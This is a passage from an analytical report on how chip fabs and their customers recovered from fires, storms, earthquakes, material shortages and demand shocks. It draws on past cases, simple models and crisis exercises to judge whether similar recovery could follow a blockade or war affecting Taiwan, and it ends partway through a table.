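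Logistics Matters (2020), a blog, adds that one Nokia team redesigned some chips so that other plants, including ones outside Philips, could make them. Another team looked for new manufacturers, and two existing suppliers responded within five days. This doesn't mean they delivered chips that quickly, and the blog is a weak source, but Walker and Wilson also report that Nokia lost no phone production.

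The Ericsson technician who heard about the fire did not tell his supervisor until early April. By then Nokia had reserved spare capacity at other Philips plants. Ericsson increased its own production of the chipsets in Sweden "in record time", but still fell an estimated 7 million phones short.

Nokia succeeded partly at Ericsson's expense. Apart from the chips made in Sweden and whatever Nokia's other suppliers added, the two companies were competing for the same limited spare capacity, so the outcome reflects who asked first more than how fast an industry can raise output. Ericsson also had problems besides the fire. In October 2000 its board was asking for longer standby times and built-in aerials, which suggests that customers had other reasons to prefer Nokia.

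Sheffi and Lynn (2014) draw a more optimistic lesson from the fire. They compare it with the flooding of Folgers's only American coffee plant after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The flood stopped production for three weeks but caused no coffee shortage because competitors filled the gap. The comparison works best for interchangeable chips, such as DRAM. But DRAM prices rose nearly 20% after the Wuxi fire of 2013, so interchangeability was not enough without spare capacity.

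### The car-chip shortage of 2021

The car-chip shortage is a useful test of how far existing fabs can shift their output, because it began without a disaster at a fab. Carmakers cut their chip orders in spring 2020, when the pandemic reduced car sales. Demand returned sooner than they expected, but by then foundries had filled much of their capacity with chips for phones, computers and other electronics.

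In January 2021 Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua, asking her to raise the car-chip shortage with TSMC. The American and Japanese governments made similar appeals. TSMC replied that its fabs were full but that it would reassign some capacity to car chips and hurry them through. A rushed batch goes to the front of the queue at each machine, which shortens its cycle time but delays other customers' wafers.

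In May 2021, TSMC said that it would make 60% more microcontrollers that year than in 2020. That was only about 30% more than in 2019, a fairer comparison because 2020 was a poor year. In September, Nikkei Asia reported that GlobalFoundries expected to at least double its output of car chips in 2021, though the company also warned that the wider shortage would last well into 2022.

TSMC did not say whose orders it delayed. Car chips brought in only about 3% of its revenue in 2020, so making 60% more of them would have taken the equivalent of roughly 2% of its business. Spread over hundreds of customers, such a loss is hard to notice. The same 60% increase for a customer using a third of TSMC's capacity would have taken about 20% of the total away from other customers.

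The extra chips also took time to arrive. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company had heard about the shortage in December 2020 and expected to meet its customers' minimum needs by the end of June. He also said car chips took seven or eight months to pass through the supply chain. Conditions were favourable, since no fab had been damaged and TSMC was already making these chips, so it had the masks and recipes in place.

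Weak demand can also reduce capacity. After the financial crisis, chipmakers shut fabs and the remaining capacity became scarce. *The Development of Supply Chain Risk Management Over Time* (Norrman and Wieland, 2020) reports an Ericsson manager's estimate that closing a fab takes 15 minutes but getting it back to full production takes two years. This is a rule of thumb, but it is a good reason not to count closed fabs as a reserve. A closed fab may have none of the staff, clean air and working recipes that an idle machine in a running fab has nearby.

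### TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto

The shortage also encouraged governments to pay for new fabs. TSMC announced its first Japanese fab, in Kikuyo near Kumamoto, in November 2021. The July 2026 earthquake stopped this plant for about a week.

| Date | Stage | Months since construction began |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Construction begins | 0 |
| February 2024 | Official opening | 22 |
| December 2024 | Volume production begins | 32 |

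TSMC's first fab in Arizona took roughly three and a half years from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. The comparison is inexact because this fab makes much more advanced 4 nm chips.

Several conditions helped in Kumamoto. Contractors worked around the clock. The fab was designed for processes between 12 and 28 nm, which do not need EUV machines. TSMC had been running these processes in Taiwan for years, so its engineers could bring tested recipes. The site is beside Sony's image-sensor plant, in an area with chip suppliers and experienced workers. Sony and Denso, both future customers, invested in the project, and the Japanese government offered up to ¥476 billion, around two-fifths of the planned cost at the time.

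Experience seems to have sped up fab construction before. In June 2000 TSMC and Philips were building a fab in Singapore with a capacity of 30,000 wafers a month. TSMC (2000) reported that, by combining what both companies knew, the team had built it faster than either had built a fab before. But the announcement came when the building was ready for its machines, before the fab had any chips to sell.

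Kumamoto opened after 22 months, which is also within SIA's average of 18 to 24 months for building a fab. The project was therefore fast compared with Arizona, but not unusually fast for the industry. Volume production began another ten months later, and more builders could have done little to shorten that period. TSMC could also still send engineers from Taiwan, where its other fabs were running normally.

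### What moved, and whose capacity it used

| Case | What moved elsewhere | How soon | Source of the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisin, 1997 | Over 90% of its brake valves | About two weeks | General-purpose machines, some probably idled by Toyota's shutdown |
| Philips, 2000 | Enough chips to keep Nokia's phone production going | Exact date unclear | Spare capacity at Philips and other suppliers |
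| Naka, 2011 | 10% of capacity, then 50% (expected) | 3 months, then 7 | Renesas's other fabs and foundries |
| AKM, 2020 | Some car chips | Samples by early 2021 | Borrowed capacity, including at a nearly full Naka |
| AKM, 2020 | Audio converters, as new models | Nearly 2 years (planned) | Other companies' fabs |
| Naka, 2021 | Perhaps half to two-thirds of two months' output (planned) | Within months | Renesas's other fabs and busy foundries |
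| Shortage, 2021 | 60% more microcontrollers at TSMC (planned) | About 6 months to meet minimum needs | Other customers' wafers |

Production moved to another fab within months when that fab already made the same chips or ran a similar process. Urgency made less difference, since AKM had at least as strong a reason to hurry as Renesas and still needed nearly two years for its converters.

Nobody has published how much capacity was idle in most of these cases, so it is hard to tell new output from output diverted from other customers. In 1997 the machines were general-purpose, so almost any engineering firm could contribute some of them. In 2011 Renesas could use its own fabs, although some had only just recovered from the same earthquake. In 2021 there was very little spare capacity, and helping one customer usually meant making another wait.

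The size of the loss therefore matters as much as how easily a chip's production can move to another fab. Suppose a group of fabs can all make the same chips and together run at 90% of capacity. If a fab with 5% of the group's total capacity burns down, the others can cover its output with a little capacity to spare. If the group loses 40% of its capacity, the remaining fabs can make only two-thirds of the old output, even at full capacity. Governments can then influence which customers go short, but they cannot make up the shortfall until someone repairs or builds a fab.

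## Factories stopped by lost power or materials

Fabs that run out of electricity, gas or chemicals are the nearest peacetime parallel to a blockade. Fabs that lost all power for a few days took weeks to recover, even though they needed no rebuilding. Most fabs that lost a supplier of materials kept running, because they had stocks to use until another supplier could deliver.

### Texas, February 2021

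The winter storm that stopped NXP's two fabs in Austin also stopped the fabs there owned by Samsung and the German chipmaker Infineon. Electricity was so short that the authorities told large industrial users to shut down. All three companies later reported their recovery, but measured it differently. The table counts days from 15 February.

| | Samsung | NXP | Infineon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or utilities back | 20 February (day 5) | By 27 February (day 12) | Within a week |
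| Production restarted | Unclear | By 11 March (day 24) | By 19 March (day 32) |
| Old output | 90% on 31 March (day 44), normal by late April | "Fully back on line" by late April | June, for most products (expected) |
| Reported loss | About 71,000 wafers, worth ₩300–400 billion (up to $360 million) | About a month of production by 11 March, and $100 million of revenue (expected) | Revenue in the high tens of millions of euros (expected) |

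Samsung's Austin fab was without power for at most five days, according to KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze*. After power returned, the fab took another 39 days to get production back to 90%. Kim (2021) reports in *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown* that a Samsung executive told investors 71,000 wafers "were affected". That figure may include wafers the fab never started as well as those it had to scrap.

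TrendForce expected a faster recovery. While the power was still off, it predicted that Samsung's line would return to full operation after "at least one week", according to Evertiq. It had forecast the recovery from the 2013 Wuxi fire well by looking at earlier fires, but a total loss of utilities had fewer precedents. NXP had experienced nothing like it in more than 30 years in Austin.

Infineon's recovery looks the slowest of the three, possibly because the company was describing a later stage. Infineon (2021) reported on 19 March that its tools were working and production had resumed, and that output would return to its previous level in June. If "output" means finished chips, the June date roughly fits a March restart and a cycle time of around 12 weeks. Samsung's 90% seems to refer to the fab's activity, so its customers probably waited longer than that figure suggests.

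The effect on the companies' revenue was also delayed. On 11 March, NXP (2021) expected no change to its January–March revenue but a reduction of about $100 million in the following quarter. Infineon's revenue grew only 1% in April–June despite strong demand. Its *Earnings Release* (2021) attributed the slow growth to the aftermath of the storm and to pandemic limits at a plant in Malaysia. Infineon could not make up the lost production afterwards because its fab was already running at full capacity. A half-empty fab could have raised its output for a few months and recovered much of the lost volume.

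### Why days without power cost weeks

NXP had prepared for a loss of utilities. According to its account of the restart, it switched from natural gas to diesel, could make its own nitrogen, and had about 20 people at each site around the clock, many sleeping on cots.

A fab without power deteriorates even when backup systems keep it safe. Dust and damp get into the cleanroom. Bacteria can grow in the ultrapure water standing in the pipes, so crews have to flush and disinfect the system before using the water on wafers.

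Furnaces are particularly hard to restart. They heat wafers in quartz tubes, and normal use leaves a thin film on the tube walls. As a tube cools, the film shrinks at a different rate from the quartz and can crack and shed flakes. Engineers may have to clean or replace the tube, heat it slowly and check that the temperature is even along its length. In other tools, which work under vacuum, air and moisture leak in once the pumps stop, and removing the moisture can take a long time.

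Wafers also deteriorate while the line is stopped. Some steps have to follow one another within hours because freshly cleaned silicon and bare metal react with air. A wafer stranded between two such steps may be useless, but one stopped at a safer point can often continue after inspection.

Cold made this worse in Texas, where copper coils burst and a cast-iron valve cracked. But much of the delay came from checks that any full shutdown requires, which is why even a planned restart takes NXP two weeks. After the storm, about 12 days passed between staff returning to the cleanrooms and the announcement of initial operations. So thousands of extra helpers, like those at Naka in 2011, probably could not have brought that date forward much, though they might have sped up the repairs and the later increase in production.

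A small amount of electricity may make a large difference to a fab's recovery. Ed Latson, head of a local manufacturers' association, told KVUE that fabs are not meant to be turned off completely and need "idle power", enough to protect the machines and the wafers inside them and to run the safety systems. TSMC's quick recovery after the 1999 earthquake fits this, since the company had part of its usual electricity within days. However, its processes were much simpler than today's, and it did not face frost.

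### Stoppages of minutes and hours

On 13 September 2021, a 20-minute power cut halted production at Infineon's fab in Dresden, according to SemiMedia's *Infineon Dresden was forced to suspend production due to power outages* (2021). Backup generators do not prevent such a halt if they supply only the safety systems or take even a few seconds to start.

Generators at the fab also don't help if the power fails at a supplier. In September 2025, a power fault at a plant run by the industrial gas company Linde cut off gases to TSMC's fab in Arizona, which makes chips for Apple, Nvidia and AMD. Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped* cites unnamed sources who said the fab stopped for at least a few hours and TSMC scrapped thousands of wafers.

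The evidence for the stoppage is stronger than the evidence for how much it cost. *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that TSMC confirmed the supplier's outage but not the lost wafers. Culpium suggested that the stoppage might help explain a 99% fall in the Arizona unit's quarterly profit, but TSMC attributed the fall to the cost of starting to build another fab there. TSMC's explanation is plausible because profits at a new site are small and change easily.

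Culpium's sources expected hardly any effect on customers. The Arizona fab was still small, and TSMC had already made many of the same products in Taiwan. TSMC also runs much of its own gas supply in Taiwan, so a fault like this one may be less likely there.

### Resin, wafers and quartz

A shortage of a single material gives more warning than a power cut. On 4 July 1993, an explosion stopped a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. The plant made roughly 60% of the world's high-grade epoxy resin for chip packages, the black plastic cases that protect the silicon. Memory chip prices rose sharply within weeks because buyers expected packaging lines to run out of resin.

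Chip production did not collapse as feared, because packaging firms had resin in stock, rival resin producers made more, and Sumitomo repaired its plant within months. The price rise therefore came more from fear and hoarding than from a shortage of chips.

The 2011 earthquake interrupted the supply of several materials at once. It stopped Shin-Etsu's wafer plant at Shirakawa and MEMC's at Utsunomiya, which by a common estimate together made about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers. MEMC restarted after about a month, and Shin-Etsu returned to full output around the summer. Stocks and other wafer makers covered much of the gap. Demand was also lower for a while because the earthquake had stopped some of the fabs that used the wafers.

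The earthquake also severely damaged petrochemical complexes on the coast. Matsuo reports that hydrogen peroxide, which fabs use to clean wafers, ran short as a result. He also lists nitrogen trifluoride, a gas that cleans the inside of production machines, among the affected products. The size and duration of these shortages are less clear. They did not prevent Renesas from restarting Naka in June.

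In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina whose mines supply about 70% to 90% of the world's very pure quartz, depending on the estimate. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles made from this quartz, then draw it into the crystals that become wafers. Sibelco, the larger of the two mining companies there, was producing again about two weeks later, and no fab seems to have stopped for lack of quartz.

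Spruce Pine had the largest market share of these suppliers but caused the least disruption, because its mines restarted quickly and are several production steps away from a fab. Quartz miners, crucible makers, wafer makers and chipmakers each hold some stock, which together can keep fabs supplied through a two-week gap in mining, but not through a year-long one.

### The helium shortage of 2026

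Chipmakers use helium to draw heat away from wafers, and no affordable gas works as well. A physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said neon might cost 10,000 times as much.

In early March 2026, Iranian strikes took most of Qatar's Ras Laffan industrial complex offline, removing an estimated 27–30% of the world's helium supply, according to TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026). Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz also stranded about 200 of the special containers that carry helium. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant quoted in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*, thought it could take months to reposition and refill them, and warned that chipmakers would be hit hard.

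Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. In 2025, its chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea had bought 64.7% of its helium there. Russia and China then made the shortage worse by restricting exports to protect their own users. Russia imposed export controls in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China announced a temporary export ban on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

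Chip production nevertheless continued. Ten weeks into the shock, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or output. The clearest cost was at GlobalFoundries, which expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin each quarter for the rest of the year. In March, Hutcheson had predicted little effect, so he had some reason to look for evidence that he was right. But Marketplace found much the same in November, eight months after the strikes, when Qatar's helium was still cut off. A chemistry professor it interviewed had heard of no plant closures. At Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, only one of three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries.

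Helium stocks helped at first, though estimates of their size varied. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking* cites a consultant who thought chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply and a Taiwanese think-tank director who thought TSMC had enough for "several months". Liquid helium slowly boils away even in insulated containers, so large reserves are hard to keep.

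New deliveries then took over from the stocks. By July, the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Chipmakers also had an advantage over other buyers. Kornbluth told Fortune (2026) that the helium industry allocates supplies by importance in a shortage, which puts chipmakers ahead of party balloon sellers. Chipmakers can usually pay more for helium, too.

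Recycling probably helped TSMC less than its recovery rate suggests. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson, but it already did much of this before the war, so its normal purchases and stocks were presumably smaller. Only additional recycling makes a given stock last longer. The existing systems mainly helped by reducing the amount of helium TSMC had to find elsewhere.

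### How much time a stock buys

A simple sum shows how long a fab can continue at its normal rate:

weeks before cutting production = weeks of normal use in stock ÷ share of supply lost

A fab with six weeks of helium in stock can run for 20 weeks before it has to cut back if it loses 30% of its supply, just under seven weeks if it loses 88%, and six weeks if it loses everything. Taiwan's chipmakers needed new suppliers quickly in 2026 because they had depended so heavily on one country.

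A fab can run only until its first essential material runs out. One with six months of helium but three weeks of a necessary cleaning chemical would have to stop after three weeks unless it is resupplied. Fortune reported that South Korea's government was monitoring 14 chipmaking materials because of their vulnerability to the war. Electricity is even harder to stockpile, because a fab cannot store enough generator fuel to run production for long.

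A stock of materials also gives the owner time to stop production carefully. NXP had little warning in Texas, but an owner who knows a chemical will run out in three weeks can stop starting new wafers, finish those nearly done and store the rest at safe points in the process. If the cleanroom still has power, restarting should take closer to NXP's planned two weeks than to the months that followed the Texas storm.

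In all these cases, the missing supply returned within days or months, or other sellers could replace it. American helium could reach Taiwan in 2026 because the sea route to the island was open. A blockade would close that route.

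## What comparisons, models and crisis exercises add

Nobody has had to restart a large part of the world's chip industry after a blockade or a war, so any estimate for Taiwan has to be an extrapolation from smaller events. The simplest way to start is to compare past recoveries.

### The recoveries in one table

Days count from the start of each event. Some dates are company forecasts, and some companies reported 90% of output instead of 100%.

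| Event | Class of disruption | Share of tools lost | Days to restart | Days to full capacity | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, earthquake, 1999 | Mostly interruption | Not published | By 5 | 8 (to 90%) | Not published |
| Sony Kikuyo, earthquake, 2026 | Interruption | None reported | 7 | About 18 (expected) | Partner companies |
| Samsung Austin, storm, 2021 | Interruption | Not published | Unclear | 44 (to 90%) | Not published |
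| NXP Austin, storm, 2021 | Interruption, then some damage | Not published | By 24 | About 70 | Not published |
| Infineon Austin, storm, 2021 | Interruption | Not published | By 32 | June, for most products (expected) | Not published |
| Renesas Kawashiri, earthquake, 2026 | Light repairable damage | None reported | 7 | 26 | Not published |
| Sony Kikuyo, earthquakes, 2016 | Repairable damage | Not published | 35 (planned) | About 105 | Not published |
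| Renesas Naka, fire, 2021 | Repairable damage | About 4% | 29 | 97 | Up to 1,600 people a day |
| SK Hynix Wuxi, fire, 2013 | Repairable damage | Not published | Accounts differ | About 150 | Not published |
| Renesas Naka, earthquake, 2011 | Repairable damage | Not published | 82 | About 140 to over 200 (accounts differ) | Up to 2,500 people a day |
| AKM Nobeoka, fire, 2020 | Loss | Not published | No known restart | None | Other chipmakers made some of its chips |

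The extent of the damage explains the broad order of recovery times. The fabs that stayed largely intact were making wafers again within about a month. All but Infineon's were at or near their old output within ten weeks, and Infineon's June date may refer to finished chips. The badly damaged fabs that recovered took roughly three to seven months.

The 2011 earthquake allows a cleaner comparison because it stopped five fabs all owned by Renesas. Matsuo reports that the Tsuruoka and Tsugaru fabs resumed production at the end of March and the Kofu and Takasaki fabs in early April, about three to four weeks after the earthquake. The Naka fab, which had by far the worst damage, took almost twelve weeks.

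Recovery times vary so much within each class that only a rough range can be given. NXP's fabs in Texas lost their utilities and took about 70 days to recover, while Renesas's Kawashiri plant had cracked walls and water leaks and took 26 days.

The share of tools lost should be a better guide to recovery time, but only Renesas published that figure, for the 2021 fire. One figure isn't enough to work out how recovery time grows with damage. The relationship is probably not smooth anyway, since one missing polisher seems to have held the whole Naka line at 88%.

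The figures for outside help are even less useful for forecasting, because companies send the most people to the worst-damaged fabs.

### Why so few cases cannot give a forecast

Most of these recoveries are well documented because they succeeded. The table would probably show worse outcomes if it included every fab that its owner quietly closed after a fire.

Even without this bias, there would be too few cases. After fires that destroyed equipment, Naka and Wuxi returned to full capacity, but Nobeoka apparently never reopened. If these three fabs were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of such fabs that never reopen would run from about 1% to 91%. The true uncertainty is larger because the sample is not random.

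Past recoveries can be a poor guide when the lost part is harder to replace. After the Aisin fire of 1997, other suppliers replaced Toyota's missing brake valves so quickly that Toyota kept a single supplier for them. When an earthquake stopped the piston-ring maker Riken in 2007, Toyota's plants closed for only three days. The average of these two cases suggested that Toyota would recover from losing a supplier in about a week. When it lost a microcontroller supplier in 2011, recovery took three months because microcontrollers were harder to make elsewhere than brake valves or piston rings.

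Comparisons can still help when the cases are similar enough. TrendForce used them successfully for Wuxi but not for Texas, and a wartime disruption in Taiwan would resemble past cases even less than the Texas storm did.

### Time to recover and time to survive

A carmaker with thousands of suppliers can't predict which of them will have a fire. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, describe a model for Ford that puts the probability of a disaster aside and calculates how much harm each possible stoppage would do. It relies on two measures:

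- Time to recover (TTR) is how long a site needs to return to full function after a disruption.
- Time to survive (TTS) is how long the rest of the supply chain can carry on without loss if that site stops.

If a fab needs twelve weeks to recover and its customer can survive for three, the customer loses about nine weeks of production. Supply Chain Dive says that in a resilient supply chain, the time to survive should exceed the time to recover at every site.

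The model starts with a map of suppliers, factories, stocks and products. It removes one site for the length of its TTR and finds the response that loses the fewest sales or the least profit. Possible responses include moving stock, buying elsewhere and idling some plants. The model then restores that site and repeats this for the next. Toyota made a similar choice by hand in 2011, when it restarted production with three popular hybrid models while parts were scarce.

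Ford had more than 4,000 direct supplier sites, and its managers estimated that analyzing them all with traditional risk methods would take two or three years. In the model, which covered 4,534 sites, losing any one of 2,773 would have had no effect on vehicle sales, while losing any one of 408 would have had a very high impact. These figures come from disguised versions of Ford's data, so the proportions are only indicative. Some of the largest risks were at suppliers of parts on which Ford spent relatively little. This is consistent with the Naka case, in which a shortage of small controllers held up whole cars.

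However, the model might well have missed Naka, because carmakers know little about their suppliers' suppliers. It can simulate stoppages at several sites at once, but its users must first know which sites depend on the same fab.

Estimates of recovery time are another weak point. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that suppliers may be too optimistic about how fast they can recover. SK Hynix, Philips and AKM certainly were, but Renesas was too pessimistic in 2011 and nearly exact at Kawashiri in 2026. Because the error can go either way, it makes sense to begin with the time to survive. If a customer can last for a year, it hardly matters whether the supplier needs one month or three.

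A single recovery date also leaves out what a fab produces while it is still recovering. A model that treated Naka's burned line as stopped for all 97 days in 2021 would overstate lost production by about four-fifths.

The simple subtraction also fits 2011 badly, predicting a severe chip shortage from June to August, when car production recovered. The measures are better at identifying where problems might arise than at predicting how many cars a company will lose.

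### How many months of chips to hold

The same reasoning gives a rough answer to how many chips customers should store. After the earthquake, Renesas set itself a target of restarting within one month if an equally strong earthquake struck again. Matsuo assumes that production would then need another two months to return to its old level, and leaves open how much stock customers should hold. On his assumptions, and with no second source, the sum is:

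stock needed = 1 month to restart + 2 months of production = 3 months

The same sum comes to five months if the restart takes three months, as it did in 2011. Renesas's advice to hold 3.5 to 4.5 months of chips falls between the two totals. The press reported this advice in December 2011, three months before it reported the one-month target, so Renesas may have meant it for fabs it had only partly strengthened, with second sources covering some of the gap.

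Customers may need less than the three-month figure if many part-made wafers survive, as about three-quarters did in the 2021 fire, or more if the fab is slow to fill up again. Kawashiri took 19 days to go from restart to full wafer input in 2026, which means it lost about ten days of production if input rose steadily.

Renesas thought its customers' ordinary stocks would be enough if it could restart in a month, but the size of ordinary stocks changes. The typical stock of chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021, according to US Commerce Department findings reported in *Chip armageddon reveals how terrifyingly fragile the U.S. supply chain actually is* (Leonhardt, 2022). Even the 2019 level would have covered less than half of the three months.

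Low stocks are partly a deliberate choice. Companies that follow Toyota's methods hold enough parts to cope with icy roads or a minor stoppage at a supplier, but don't try to insure against earthquakes this way (Michel Baudin's blog, 2020). Storing chips is also expensive for a company like Renesas, which had 100,000 products, compared with about 40,000 at foreign chipmakers of similar size.

Matsuo doubts that Toyota, Denso and Renesas would each hold the right amount of stock if left to themselves, because the cost and the benefit fall on different companies. He argues that Toyota should directly manage stocks of its most important parts along the whole supply chain. This is sensible for a carmaker with Toyota's power over its suppliers, but a small chip buyer could hardly do the same.

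Renesas has not yet had to meet the one-month target after shaking as strong as that of the 2011 earthquake. The Naka line restarted 29 days after the 2021 fire, and the factory recovered in about a week from the 2022 earthquake, which shook it less.

Toyota was more ambitious, announcing a programme to cut recovery times throughout its supply base to two weeks, according to Supply Chain Digest. A supplier can meet such a target without repairing anything if another plant makes up the volume, for example by adding a shift. This could work for brake valves, but for chips it would require finished stock or a second fab already making them.

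### What the 2011 earthquake did to other firms

Inventories matter less if firms can easily switch to other inputs. Economists have used the 2011 earthquake in Japan to measure how easily firms can switch, because it badly damaged some suppliers but left most of the country physically intact.

They describe the ease of switching with a number called the elasticity of substitution:

ratio of input A to input B = constant × (price of B ÷ price of A)^elasticity

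Suppose the price of Japanese parts doubles relative to that of other parts. If the elasticity is zero, a firm keeps using the two in fixed proportions, as a carmaker does with engines and wheels. If it is 0.2, the firm raises the ratio of other parts to Japanese parts by only 15%. If it is 1.2, the ratio more than doubles.

Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, tracked the monthly effects in the United States. They linked confidential customs records to firm ownership data and compared American subsidiaries of Japanese companies with other multinational firms of similar size and industry. The Japanese subsidiaries bought about 22% of their inputs from Japan, compared with 1% for the other firms. Because no monthly production data existed, they used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy for its output.

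Output at the Japanese subsidiaries fell at once, by about the same percentage as their imported parts, which suggests that they could hardly replace the missing parts. A firm that simply shrinks would also use fewer parts, but it would cut its workforce too, and the researchers found that the subsidiaries had not significantly changed theirs. The missing parts are therefore the better explanation for the fall in output.

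A fuller model gave an elasticity of 0.2 between Japanese parts and other materials. The elasticity between all materials and a firm's own labour and machines was only 0.03, so having plenty of workers did almost nothing to make up for missing parts. Other American firms that bought from Japan could switch between materials more easily, with estimated elasticities of 0.42 to 0.62.

Japanese evidence covers many more firms but a longer period. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records of 750,237 Japanese firms, including who bought from whom, to compare annual sales before and after the earthquake. Compared with firms with more distant connections, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at firms with a supplier in the disaster area and 2.8 points lower at those firms' customers. Growth was also 3.1 points lower at suppliers of firms in the disaster area.

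The researchers then estimated that the earthquake cut Japan's economic growth the following year by 0.47 percentage points. Without trade between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the loss would have been 0.21 points, so supply chains more than doubled the damage. This estimate depends on a model that assumes the disaster destroyed about a third of the capital of every firm in the area.

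Carvalho and colleagues estimate the elasticity between different firms' inputs at 1.18, far higher than the 0.2 from the American study. They point out that the American estimates cover a few months and theirs a year. Firms can find and test new suppliers in a year, which fits the slow growth of Renesas's second sources in 2011. Annual figures may also hide temporary shortages. For example, Toyota's Japanese output was 33.5% higher in October 2011 than a year earlier, which made up for some of the cars it had failed to build in the spring.

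Neither study measured the effect of losing chips specifically. Carvalho and colleagues did not include Hitachinaka, the site of the Naka plant, in the 41 municipalities they counted as the disaster area, so their comparison group may contain some firms that ran short of Naka's chips. That would make the estimated harm slightly too small. More importantly, an average over hundreds of thousands of firms mostly reflects suppliers that are easier to replace. The 3.8-point loss of growth is a poor guide to the effect of losing a critical chip, given that Toyota's Japanese output fell 78% in April 2011.

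When buyers cannot switch, prices rise. A 2023 working paper from the US International Trade Commission, summarised by the American think tank ITIF (2025), estimates that a major disruption in Taiwan would raise the price of logic chips in the United States by 59%. DRAM prices also rose after the much smaller loss at Wuxi, so prices would clearly rise, but estimates of how much depend heavily on how easily buyers can switch in the model.

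### RAND's exercise with American officials and companies

Models leave out what governments would do. The American research organisation RAND explored this with a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented crisis (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023, *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*). The players came from the US executive branch, Congress and industries that use chips. They deliberated in three separate teams, then met to compare decisions. RAND's staff supplied the actions of China, Taiwan and everyone else.

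Both scenarios began in 2025 with China inspecting all traffic to and from Taiwan and forbidding exports of advanced chips to the United States. In the first, Taiwan agreed to unification after a year, and China took over the fabs without stopping them. Many skilled workers then left. The government teams wanted to restrict China's access to chip designs and know-how, but the industry team wanted to keep doing business with the fabs and saw American policy as the greater danger. Customers' access to fabs under Chinese control may therefore depend on their own governments as well as on China's.

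In the second scenario, Taiwan refused to unify and stopped all exports of its advanced chips. China cut off almost all of the island's fuel imports, and chip production fell to zero. This time the industry team asked the government to decide who should get the remaining chips, a degree of intervention not seen in the United States since the Second World War.

The researchers concluded that Washington would have only bad choices: give in to China, accept years of economic damage, or go to war, an option the exercise excluded. They also estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to replace Taiwan's production, even on optimistic assumptions. This estimate is the researchers' own judgement rather than a result of the exercise, though it is consistent with the time TSMC took to build single fabs in Kumamoto and Arizona.

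The exercise shows how well prepared its participants were. Many were surprised by how much the United States depended on Taiwan, and the government teams first asked for more analysis. Japanese carmakers had the same problem after the 2011 earthquake. The exercise is much weaker evidence of what China would do, since nobody played China.

Some players suggested stockpiling chips. Martin and colleagues reject this for advanced chips, because firms design each one for a specific product, so a government could not collect a general-purpose reserve. The argument is convincing against a national stockpile but doesn't rule out Renesas's approach, in which each customer stores the chips it already uses. A company that replaces its chips with better ones every year would pay more for this than a carmaker, because its unused stock would become outdated sooner.

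The exercise also left out repair. In the second scenario the fabs were intact but short of fuel, so the fastest way to restore supply would have been to end the quarantine and restart them. The players could not test how long a restart would take, and the recoveries in Texas are more informative about that.

### Taiwan's own exercises

Taiwanese think tanks ran exercises in 2023 and March 2024 that dealt more directly with the fabs. Richard Chen, a former commander of Taiwan's navy who now sits in its legislature, designed the 2023 exercise with military and other specialists, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. He thought a well-known American war game earlier that year had focused too much on the fighting. In most versions of that game, Taiwan and its allies defeated a Chinese invasion, but the island had no electricity or basic services afterward.

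The 2023 exercise assumed a Chinese invasion in 2027 and examined how the chip industry would cope with a blockade. Its participants found that some of the chemicals and gases fabs use have expiry dates, so production could stop if the blockade lasted more than three months. A fab with a year's supply of a chemical that keeps for three months could use only three months' worth. In RAND's scenario, the fabs stopped for lack of fuel instead, which could happen well before any chemical expires.

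Participants also proposed ways to protect materials, skilled staff and equipment so that fabs could resume production or rebuild after a conflict. The 2024 exercise focused more on energy policy and foreign competition, but it also recommended that the government treat the staff, equipment, materials and intellectual property behind advanced chips as strategic assets. The AKM fire supports the emphasis on staff, since the company moved its engineers to other jobs while the ruined fab stood idle.

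The 2023 participants expected orders for advanced chips to return to Taiwan once its fabs were running again, provided the conflict had not damaged TSMC's ability to make them. They were less hopeful about older chips, which customers can more often buy elsewhere. They suggested paying for the recovery with loans and tax cuts backed by the government's financial stabilisation fund, but judged its NT$500 billion too small for a crisis on this scale.

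## Would the same methods work after a disruption in Taiwan?

The hope of a quick recovery in Taiwan rests on an argument from precedent. Outsiders helped get Naka running again within three months, so a larger effort, with more money and urgency behind it, could do the same for TSMC's fabs. The argument works only if those fabs would have six things that Naka had in 2011:

1. The building still stands.
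2. The staff are safe and able to get to work.
3. Engineers can repair or replace the machines.
4. The toolmakers' own engineers can reach the site.
5. Power, gases and chemicals arrive.
6. The rest of the industry has people, parts and capacity to spare.

| Condition | Interruption | Repairable damage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Intact | Mostly sound | Destroyed or out of reach |
| Staff | Mostly present | Present after an earthquake, less surely after an attack | Many may have fled or been killed |
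| Machines | Intact if kept dry and clean | Mostly repairable | Need replacing, or in hostile hands |
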